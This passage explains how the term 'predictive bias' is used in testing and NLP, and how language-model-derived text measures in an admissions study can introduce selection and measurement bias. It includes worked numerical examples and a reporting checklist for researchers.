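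However, the disagreement was mostly about fairness and less about the term "predictive bias". Aguinis and Culpepper quote the 2014 edition of the American testing standards, which uses the term for differences between groups in the relationship between scores and outcomes, including systematic deviations from a common regression line. This is essentially Cleary's meaning. Shah and colleagues took the term from educational testing but based their definition on a statement that differs from the field's current usage, so a psychologist and an NLP researcher who both report "no predictive bias" may have tested different things.

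### When a text model supplies a variable

Social scientists increasingly use language models to turn texts into variables, and such studies can have both statistical bias and predictive bias. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy to learn how much scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, help in choosing students who will get good grades. They used language models to extract 396 measures from transcripts, CVs, essays and letters of recommendation, including how strongly a letter endorsed the applicant's quantitative skills.

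Using test scores raised the expected grade average of the admitted class by 0.05 points when added to basic information about applicants, but by only 0.03 points when the additional measures from the documents were also included. The conclusion that test scores add little therefore depends partly on measures that language models produced.

Only the 2,159 students who enrolled had grades, which could introduce selection bias. Admission also depends on everything the committee values, so enrolled students with weak scores may tend to have unusually strong letters. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the missing grades from other information about the applicants and got similar results when they used only enrolled students. They acknowledge that unobserved differences between the two groups of applicants could still bias their estimates.

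The text measures can introduce errors even if the sample is perfect. Suppose half the letters for men and half the letters for women are strong. A model correctly labels 90% of the strong letters for men but only 70% of those for women, and never labels a weak letter as strong. The study would then find strong letters for 45% of the men and 35% of the women, a false 10-point difference caused by the model's error disparity.

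A model with equal error rates for two groups has no error disparity, but it can still give a biased estimate of the difference between them. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have strong letters, and the model misclassifies 10% of strong letters and 10% of the others in both groups. It will classify 58% of men's letters and 42% of women's as strong, so the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 16.

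A researcher who uses a text model in this way should therefore state:

1. what the study estimates, whether that is a share, a causal effect or a prediction, and for which population;
2. how texts and outcomes entered the data, and whether that could depend on the outcome or on what the texts contain;
3. who labelled a random sample of the texts by hand, and how often the model's false positives and misses occur at different values of every other variable in the analysis, including the outcome;
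4. which ideal distribution the study uses, if it reports an outcome disparity;
5. how the main result changes after correcting for the model's errors and for selection.

The third item goes beyond a normal audit for predictive bias, which covers only human attributes such as gender or age. If a model overrates the letters of students who later get high grades, the study will exaggerate how well letters predict grades, even if the model's errors are the same for every demographic group.

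The researcher can also use the hand-labelled sample to correct the shares. In the example with equal numbers of strong letters, the researcher would find that the model misses about 15 strong letters in every 100 written for women. Adding those 15 points to the reported 35% gives the true share of 50%. The correction has sampling error, which the researcher should include in the confidence interval.
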